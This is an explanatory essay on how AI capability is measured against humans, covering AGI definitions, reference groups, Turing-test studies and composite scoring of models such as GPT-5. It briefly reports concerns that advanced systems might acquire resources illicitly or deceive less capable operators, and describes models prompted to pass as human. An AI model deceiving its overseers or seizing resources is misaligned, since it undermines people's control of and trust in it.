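# Human cognition as the yardstick for general intelligence and human-level AI

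## What it means to measure intelligence against humans

People usually describe how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by comparing it with humans. Researchers and companies call a system "human-level", or say that it has or lacks "general intelligence", and many treat matching humans as the field's main milestone. But they do not all have the same humans in mind. They also disagree about how much humans differ in ability, and therefore about how long a system would take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best.

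Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in great quantities of text. Four professors at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) argued in a Comment for the journal *Nature* that these models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, in the university's news account, explains their reasoning that no individual person knows everything or solves every problem, so nobody should demand that of a machine, and "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said of the same class of systems in February 2026, "I don't think we're there yet". According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he is waiting for "true creativity",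 by which he means posing the right question as well as answering it, which he thinks separates great scientists from good ones. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea umană* describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Almost no adult would pass that test, but the choice of humans explains only part of the disagreement. Hassabis also complained that the models make mistakes in elementary mathematics, plan poorly over long periods and stop learning once they are released, whereas ordinary adults keep learning. The four professors also compare models with experts. They think current models reach an expert tier, with olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving. They place revolutionary discoveries like Einstein's in a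 superhuman tier above that, while Hassabis considers the ability to make such discoveries part of general intelligence.

### General intelligence, AGI and "human-level"

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide variety of problems, including new ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system with this ability, and most definitions also require a level of performance based on that of humans. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it again around 2001 as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The term caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer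 scientist Melanie Mitchell connects its popularity with projects like Deep Blue, which beat the world's best chess player but could do nothing else.

Generality and level of performance are separate matters. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, drawing on Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely write. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with the language models of a few years ago. Anyone who accepts this needs only a very weak human comparison, or none. But he also observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean something close to superhuman intelligence. Whether a machine qualifies in that sense depends on which humans it has to beat.

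The research group AI Impacts (2014) defines "human-level" AI as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do. The reference group is the humans a system is compared with, such as ordinary adults, trained professionals, or the best in the world.

Humans serve as the yardstick mainly because they are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everybody accepts, and there is no agreed definition to use instead. When Legg and his fellow computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence, they found about seventy, no two quite the same, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. There is also no generally accepted test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) acknowledges before reviewing a long list of candidates. Without an agreed definition or test, it is natural to point to a known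 example and ask for another like it.

Defining general intelligence by pointing to humans is difficult because humans have many other features. Chen and his colleagues try to separate the two. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require a working body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

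Using humans as the yardstick also has a practical justification, which still holds despite Gopnik's objection. Employers and governments want to know which human work machines will be able to do, so they need a comparison with human performance, whatever that performance may reveal about intelligence.

### The four choices inside "human-level"

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had brought in "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a threshold. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to OpenAI's older phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter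 at what?" She also asked under what conditions and with what tools.

Anyone who calls a system human-level is in effect choosing which people to compare it with, which tasks to use, how much training to allow, and whether one person must do all the tasks or each can be done by whoever is best at it.

Comparisons between AI and humans use very different people as the standard. Fortune (2026) quotes a common definition that requires AGI to match a "well-educated adult". Google DeepMind's levels for general systems start at the ability of an unskilled human. Goertzel has compared Astra with himself and finds that it does only what he could do, but faster. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh's test is demanding even though it uses a child, because a single failure on a child's task would refute the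 claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, thinks that people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no "human level".

The tasks on which machines are compared with humans have changed over time. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Machines continued to struggle with physical objects, and Mitchell observes that definitions of AGI then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work", but Rebecca Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions determine what is economically valuable, and that care and ethical judgement are likely to count for little. Even with a fixed list of tasks, somebody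 has to combine the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a psychological model of human abilities and gives each of ten components a weight of 10%. A system that gets full marks on seven components and zero on the other three therefore scores 70%, the same as a system that gets 70% on all ten. The total hides the difference between their capability profiles, meaning their separate scores on the ten components.

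A person's test score reflects schooling as well as ability. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in Scientific American that teenagers now pass calculus courses, which people a few hundred years ago could not have done, and that this does not make them more intelligent than the adults of that time. Some tests try to remove the effect of practice. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions, so people and machines have to work out the rules and the goal as they go. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Comparing Astra with untrained adults makes sense on these puzzles, but it tells us almost nothing on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems on which OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra, because an adult without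 years of mathematical study could hardly begin them.

Another question is how much training the machine should get. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet has had an unfair advantage.

Whether to compare an AI system with one person or with many is the easiest choice to overlook, and it may change the standard the most. Suppose three people and an AI system take tests in three fields. The scores here are invented.

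| | Law | Translation | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Translator | 30 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Mathematician | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Best person in each field | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| AI system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system has a higher average than any of the three people and beats each of them in two of the three fields, but in every field one of them beats it. Whether it is "above human level" depends on whether we compare it with each person or with the best human score in each field. Aguirre defines full AGI by the combined standard, as performance at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks. He acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence, only large collections of experts.

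A related difficulty arises even when the standard is a single person. If a machine must be at least as good as that person at every skill, it qualifies only when its weakest skill catches up, and by then its stronger skills will probably be far better than the person's. AI Impacts concludes that the first "human-level" system would look very superhuman, and that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. A looser standard would let strengths make up for weaknesses and require only that the machine be competitive with a human overall. AI Impacts considers this standard but finds it hard to define usefully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman.

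### Cost and conditions

An AI could match human performance and still be too expensive or too slow to replace anyone. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces a human's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. People use the term both for AI that matches a human at any cost and speed and for AI that is also as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations. The expensive kind already matters for concerns about how people will react to such a machine, or whether it will acquire resources by illicit means. For effects on jobs or economic growth, the price has to come down first, and it is hard to say how long that would take. The AI Impacts page, written in 2014 and updated in 2022, notes that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. It also notes that an early system might be much slower than a person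 as well as more expensive.

Quality and customers' preferences raise similar problems. If machines replaced every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts, it is unclear whether they would have reproduced what hairdressers do. Machines should probably still count as human-level even if a few diners insist on human waiters.

The 2016 and 2022 expert surveys that AI Impacts cites settled several of these points by defining "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The definition specifies the tasks, cost and conditions, but not whether machines must outperform the average workers in each occupation or the best.

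Test conditions also matter a good deal. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that both setups let the model keep notes of its own choosing, but the adapter also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. It seems fair to call both figures Astra's score, so any comparison with humans needs to specify which one it uses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not claim, based on either score, that Astra is AGI.

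### The g factor

These choices would matter less if one number could represent a whole mind, and something like that number exists for humans. People who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, so a single number for each person can summarise much of the variation among people. Many psychologists attribute this correlation to an underlying property of the mind called the g factor, with g for "general". According to Scientific American, the correlation is well established but its explanation is disputed. Lupyan, among others, thinks intelligence tests reflect a culture's current values and conditions rather than a fixed general ability.

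Even if the g factor is real, it describes how people differ from one another and does not by itself rank animals or machines. Similarly, adult humans with long arms tend to have long legs, so one number for size predicts both fairly well, but it would not work for gibbons, which have very long arms and short legs. Abilities may also be related differently in machines than in people. Brain damage can take away a person's language and leave mathematics and chess intact, whereas Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's article, sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. A single ranking of machines, or of animals, might still exist, but finding out would require testing many of them on many tasks and checking whether their scores correlate as human scores do.

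Even a correct ranking of AI models by human stages of development would not show how far apart they are. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. Notes from the Circus objects that this works as a measurement only if children develop along one dimension from preschool to high school, when they may instead go through a series of quite different changes. The three models could still be in the right order, but the objection is a reason not to estimate the size of the next step from the size of the earlier ones.

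### Where the bar goes, and how far apart the points lie

Even if Chen and Hassabis agreed to use the leading scientist as their standard, they would still not know how long AI would need to get there from the level of a typical adult. If that takes only a short time, their present disagreement may not matter much, but if it takes many years, society could spend those years with machines that match most people and no great scientist. Hassabis's own forecasts give some idea of how uncertain the timing is. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away in February 2026, and two to three years away later that year.

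Four positions dominate the debate. Defenders of the ordinary-person standard count a system as generally intelligent if it matches a typical adult, an idea with roots in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in a text conversation. Defenders of the expert standard require a system to match skilled professionals or the best humans. Others define intelligence formally, without reference to humans, for instance by how well an agent does across many different environments. A fourth group holds that all humans, including Einstein, sit close together on a scale that starts with the mouse, and far above the chimpanzee, so AI could go from ordinary to best-human ability quickly. This last view is compatible with any of the other three.

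## The view that an ordinary person sets the standard

The main argument for the ordinary-person standard is that people are the agreed example of general intelligence, and most people are ordinary. If a typical nurse or bus driver fails a definition of general intelligence, the definition is wrong, just as a definition of "bird" would be wrong if it excluded sparrows.

Definitions of AGI that exclude ordinary people usually do so unintentionally, through a phrase like "anything a human can do". The phrase sounds like a description of normal ability, but it includes what Einstein could do, so a machine would have to match the best person in every field to satisfy it. People can then call AGI a human-level milestone and also call it distant because today's models fail at things almost no human can do either.

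The argument shows only that general intelligence can't require more than ordinary people have. It leaves open which of an ordinary person's abilities a machine needs, and whether a machine that performs like a person is therefore generally intelligent. The argument also depends on taking the term "AGI" literally. Someone who uses it for a technology that would transform the economy can agree that every bus driver is generally intelligent and still deny that a machine at that level would be AGI. Defenders of the expert standard take roughly this position.

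### Baby, weak and strong AGI

Ordinary people reason, but they also remember last week, find their way around a supermarket and learn a new job over several months. A 2025 proposal therefore gives different levels of AI different names. "Baby AGI" can solve new kinds of problem at a level well inside the human range, though perhaps below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to go on learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. "Superintelligence" matches the best humans. The proposer thought that baby AGI already existed, as either GPT-4 or the first models that reason at length before answering, and that weak AGI had almost arrived.

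Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* defends something like the lowest grade by comparing language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers and had far less memory, but it still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The case for naming such an early stage is partly practical, because people who hear only "this is not AGI" after each new release can't tell whether anything important has changed.

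Even under the strong grade, we have to decide how much training to assume. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so a machine that doesn't know them either could match the average person at chess. One proposal is to compare the machine with an average person who has had a month of training in the task. Another is to give both of them whatever training the task normally takes. Including training seems right, because ordinary people impress us largely by what they can learn. It also makes the standard much harder to meet, because an adult can learn a lot in a month, and learning after release is one of the things current models do worst.

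### The specialist stereotype

Ordinary abilities turned out to be harder to build into computers than the abilities people admire. Many early AI researchers worked on chess, algebra and proving theorems, which fit the stereotype of intelligence as what chess masters, mathematicians and professors do. Computers became good at these tasks before they could recognise a cup on a cluttered table or follow a conversation. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

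Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand. Seeing feels easy because a large, highly developed part of the brain does it without our noticing. We have no comparable equipment for algebra, so it feels hard. If he was right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how complex it is.

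The paradox generalises from striking cases, while the many tasks that people and computers both find easy, or both find hard, get little attention. Language models have also weakened it, since talking was hard for computers for decades and is now what these models do best. But much of the paradox still holds. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 70.8% on a set of spatial reasoning tasks on which people average 88.9%. The best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether the events in a video were physically possible. On a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in writing than when they were shown as pictures. With written descriptions, the top models outperformed most humans, so the models' difficulty seems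 to be more with seeing than with reasoning. These figures will be out of date, since GPT-4o, released fifteen months before GPT-5, had scored only 43.8% on the spatial tasks.

The stereotype also leaves out social skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in his 2007 essay "The Power of Intelligence" that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of "book smarts", such as calculus or a memory for facts. They then say that success takes more than intelligence, and mention charm or persuasiveness, but Yudkowsky objects that these also come from the brain. In his sense, a good salesman and a good physicist are both using intelligence. Roboticists make a related complaint about language. Rodney Brooks's 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" argued that researchers should start from creatures that cope with a physical world. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*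 (2026) updates that title to reflect the fact that chatbots can now write sonnets on demand.

The ordinary-person standard is therefore not easy to meet. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd lists tasks that he thinks models still did worse than almost all humans in early 2026. They include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it, knowing how confident to be in a statement, and learning from more than about a week of experience. A person needs no special talent for any of these, but a model that failed at all of them could still win a gold medal in mathematics. Todd wrote the list when GPT-5.4 was new, so some of it may no longer hold.

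### The case that models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think that models have met this standard. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require breadth across several domains and real competence in each. They think that there is no sharp threshold but that we can recognise clear cases, with humans on one side and pocket calculators on the other. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does.

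Much of their Comment argues that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability. They use the argument from inclusion against each of these supposed requirements, pointing out that people don't meet it.

This method can't address every supposed requirement, because all humans meet some of them. Everyone has a body, forms goals without being asked, and learned to talk from far less language than a model reads. Chen and colleagues respond to these requirements with imagined cases. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say we would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to us by radio. They say the same of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly but only when asked. On learning, they observe that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one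 who took one year.

These cases are less secure than the ones about ordinary people. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the definition counts the tasks humans can do, including moving objects, but the Comment later treats a demand for such tasks as bias in favour of humans. He allows that the alien might be intelligent, but on the stated definition it would not be AGI. Will Conner objected in the same discussion that critics who ask for a body mostly mean that a general intelligence has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it needs arms and legs. Hawking, the Comment's real-life example, did adapt to such feedback all his life.

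Chen and colleagues then go through evidence in three tiers. The lowest, below the expert and superhuman tiers, is a "Turing-test level", which Johnson describes as basic literacy and adequate conversation. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for leading models. That is true, but we do so because we already know a lot about people in general. A stranger who can discuss a recipe can almost certainly find the kitchen and remember the next day what she cooked. A model's success at one task is weaker evidence that it can do others.

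### The Turing test of 2025

In Turing's original game, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains it, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a man and a woman and had to tell which was which, while the man pretended to be the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The five-minute limit and 70% figure that people often quote as the pass mark come from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000.

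Johnson mentions a recent version of the Turing test in connection with the Comment. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The program won if the judge chose it, so a program indistinguishable from people would win half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the judges could usually spot a weak program.

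GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the best. When they gave it only some background information and told it to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36%. Telling a model to act shy doesn't make it reason any better, so the difference must come from its manner.

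The judges paid attention mainly to manner too. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and the reason they gave most often for a verdict was the way a witness wrote. Earlier tests, in which the judge talked to one witness at a time, suggested the same. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, against 66% for real people. They concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense isn't enough to pass. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people.

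A machine can reveal itself by knowing too much. In the 2025 test, judges were especially likely to be right when they picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something any AI would know. A model has to hide part of its ability to pass, which makes this the most literal ordinary-person test but also a strange way to measure intelligence. Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, or whether a program can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. That matters for fraud and for some jobs. As evidence of general intelligence, passing supports only the lowest of the three tiers, which is all Chen and colleagues use it for.

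The result doesn't seem to depend on American judges or on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected the model to fail. Judges in 36 games identified the witnesses correctly in 17 and wrongly in 16, and couldn't decide in 3. With so few games, the true rate of correct answers when judges decided could be from about a third to two thirds, so this is weaker evidence than the American study.

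### Objections to the claim

Critics of the *Nature* Comment mainly complain that it changes what AGI means and that it mistakes performance for intelligence. P. D. Magnus makes a version of the first complaint in *Turing cycles*. He thinks the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use interchangeably with "superintelligence". A reader who accepts the modest claim about general intelligence may therefore come away believing the much stronger claim about AGI. Magnus also thinks human-level intelligence consists of several interrelated abilities, so the answer to the Comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says more bluntly that the claim depends on changing the historical meaning of AGI.

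Gubrud's 1997 definition gives this view some support. It covers systems that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence, which goes well beyond conversation and exam problems. Gubrud didn't say which human, and nothing in his wording requires a genius. The choice of definition can also have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI. An independent panel of experts has to verify any such announcement, so it will need to know which definition to apply.

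The objection to judging intelligence by performance is more philosophical. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, says the Comment's definition is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that need intelligence. He also says it doesn't distinguish real intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. For him, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards mathematics and language as results of intelligence rather than what it consists of. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so however good their results, they produce an illusion of thought, as a stage magician produces an illusion of magic.

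Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, reaches a similar conclusion in the discussion at Daily Nous without relying on a theory of meaning. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin acknowledges that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but he uses it to argue that the right outputs don't by themselves amount to intelligence. When we hear a person talk sense, we also know that a human brain produced the words, and this knowledge rightly affects what we conclude. Similarly, someone who knows that a shop sells convincing wax fruit should look twice at an apple there.

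I think no single reply is the best one, but several points together answer much of the objection. Maudlin's table is a counterexample to defining intelligence as correct output.

The possibility that a system only looks up stored answers does less to weaken an inference from output, which is how Chen and colleagues argue. They say they are accumulating evidence and that no single test is definitive. A model that solves a problem that didn't exist when it was trained must be doing something other than looking up a stored answer. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to studies of models' internal workings, in which researchers found learned procedures that recognize and continue patterns new to the model. Maudlin's warning about wax fruit still applies to conversation, because developers train models to produce text like ours, but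 it applies much less to a new proof that a mathematician can check.

If Feser is right, a machine that made Einstein's discoveries would also be simulating intelligence, so his objection counts equally against the expert standard and gives no reason to prefer one group of humans to another. One of his readers argues that a machine able to do any human job would have enormous consequences, whether it was thinking or only simulating thought. The practical reason for comparing machines with people therefore doesn't depend on whether Feser is right about minds.

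### Anthropofabulation

Some objections to machine intelligence compare machines with idealised humans instead of real ones. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher of animal and artificial minds, coined the word "anthropofabulation" in a 2013 article on comparisons between species. It combines anthropocentrism, the habit of treating human performance as the standard, with confabulation, the sincere invention of a flattering story. Someone who commits it judges an animal against an idealised account of how humans do a task, without checking how humans really do it. For example, a sceptic might deny that a chimpanzee understands what another chimpanzee can see, because it may only be following the direction of the other's gaze. But people often rely on gaze direction too, and the sceptic doesn't conclude that they fail to understand what others can see.

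Buckner later applied the idea to AI, and it applies to several common criticisms of AI models. Some critics say that models make things up, and Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Other critics say that models only fill in gaps between their training examples. One contributor to Leiter Reports accepts this about language models, but adds that most of what humans do, including in science, is the same.

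The remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions, and this sometimes shows that the machine really is worse. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models invented far fewer, approaching the human rate without matching it. The kind of error also matters. A commenter at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and he thinks a model's errors are completely unpredictable by comparison. Defenders of AI can also make the mistake Buckner describes in reverse, by treating an occasional human lapse as equivalent to a machine's regular failure.

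### Scoring a machine against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn a standard of this kind into a measurement. They require an AGI to at least match a "well-educated adult" in the range and quality of its thinking. Their ten abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built by studying which test scores go together in large groups of people. The model has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Most major IQ tests now follow this model.

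Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, which are divided among narrower skills. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. The researchers weight the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
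| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip with fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a few nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
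| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is close to what Moravec would have predicted. It gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, four out of ten for vision, and zero for retaining new information. It scores zero there because a model stops changing when its training ends. Users can work around this by including a long record of earlier work in each prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and they think this one takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks.

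In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory when it runs inside software that keeps notes, but he doubted it would get full marks on every ability. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he said newer models had made him more confident of this. He expects routine engineering to close most of the gaps, and thinks only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

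A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. If a woman can repeat a shopping list an hour later, she can probably learn her way round a new office. These abilities go together in people, so psychologists can use the short test as a sign of the broader ability. Nobody has established that the same connections hold in language models, and a developer could train a model on shopping lists alone. The researchers partly guard against this by describing tasks in general terms and letting evaluators use the best tests available at the time.

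### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on the tenth. Its ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 81%, which sounds like a system that is slightly weak all round. Hendrycks and colleagues see the problem, and recommend publishing the whole capability profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. He uses a family of averages that depends on a number *p*:

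M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, in which high scores can fully offset low ones. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The system above has a geometric mean of zero because it has a score of zero.

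Fourati applied this to the published scores, using a slightly different total of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was 0%. The geometric mean would also have been zero, but he replaced each zero score with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on some hard reasoning tests. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

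The geometric mean has a fault of its own, which shows up when the weakest score in the example rises a little.

| Weakest score (the other nine at 90%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

Raising the score on one ability from 0% to 1% increases the geometric mean by 57 points. A system that scores 1% on memory is hardly more useful than one that scores 0%, so the increase reflects the formula more than the system's abilities. Fourati's result for GPT-5 therefore depends heavily on the tiny number he chose.

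People with disabilities raise a more basic difficulty. A blind person would lose most or all of the points for visual processing, and a deaf person those for auditory processing. Henry Molaison, a patient whom neuroscientists studied for decades, could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ stayed above average. A geometric mean would put some of these people at or near zero, so by the argument from inclusion it can't measure whether someone has general intelligence. It may still be a fair measure of how much a person or machine can do overall. Molaison couldn't live independently, and a machine with his kind of amnesia will struggle to hold down a job, however well it reasons. Fourati's claim that one severe weakness can limit what the whole system can do is therefore better supported.

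### Whether a well-educated adult is ordinary

The phrase "well-educated adult" suggests somebody between the ordinary person and the expert, but a score of 100% requires more. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree isn't enough. An adult who never studied calculus would lose two points, and one who has forgotten school geometry would lose two more. Some of the tasks suit machines better than people. Three of the ten points for visual processing are for producing images and short videos, such as a picture of a golden retriever playing in a park, which most adults can't draw well.

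So a typical adult would score below 100, and so would many well-educated ones. If AGI requires a score of 100, the definition leaves out most humans, which the argument from inclusion was supposed to prevent. The framework is still useful for showing where a model is weak. But GPT-5's 57% measures how far it is from an accomplished all-rounder. The published totals cover two models and no people, so comparing GPT-5 with an ordinary person would require giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults.

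## The view that experts set the standard

Defenders of the expert standard would give little weight to how a representative sample of adults scored on those tests. They think advanced AI matters because of its possible effects on wealth, science or safety, and most people could not do the work that produces them. A typical adult can't develop a vaccine, find a security flaw in an operating system or prove a new theorem, and neither could a machine that only matched that adult, however general it was. On this view, matching the median person is therefore not an important threshold.

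A critic of the 2025 proposal to call today's models "baby AGI" said that "if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks." In the critic's view, everything interesting that humanity does is beyond most humans, and baby AGI has little to do with the dangers Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume the word means something that powerful.

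A scale from Google DeepMind gives the argument about danger some support. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into "Levels of AGI" by how many people the systems outperform. The researchers expect widespread job losses at the "Expert" level and most of the extreme risks above it, where a system might deceive its less capable operators. They expect harm below Expert to come mostly from people's actions, such as misuse. But they think "Competent AGI", the level just below Expert, may bring rapid change to society.

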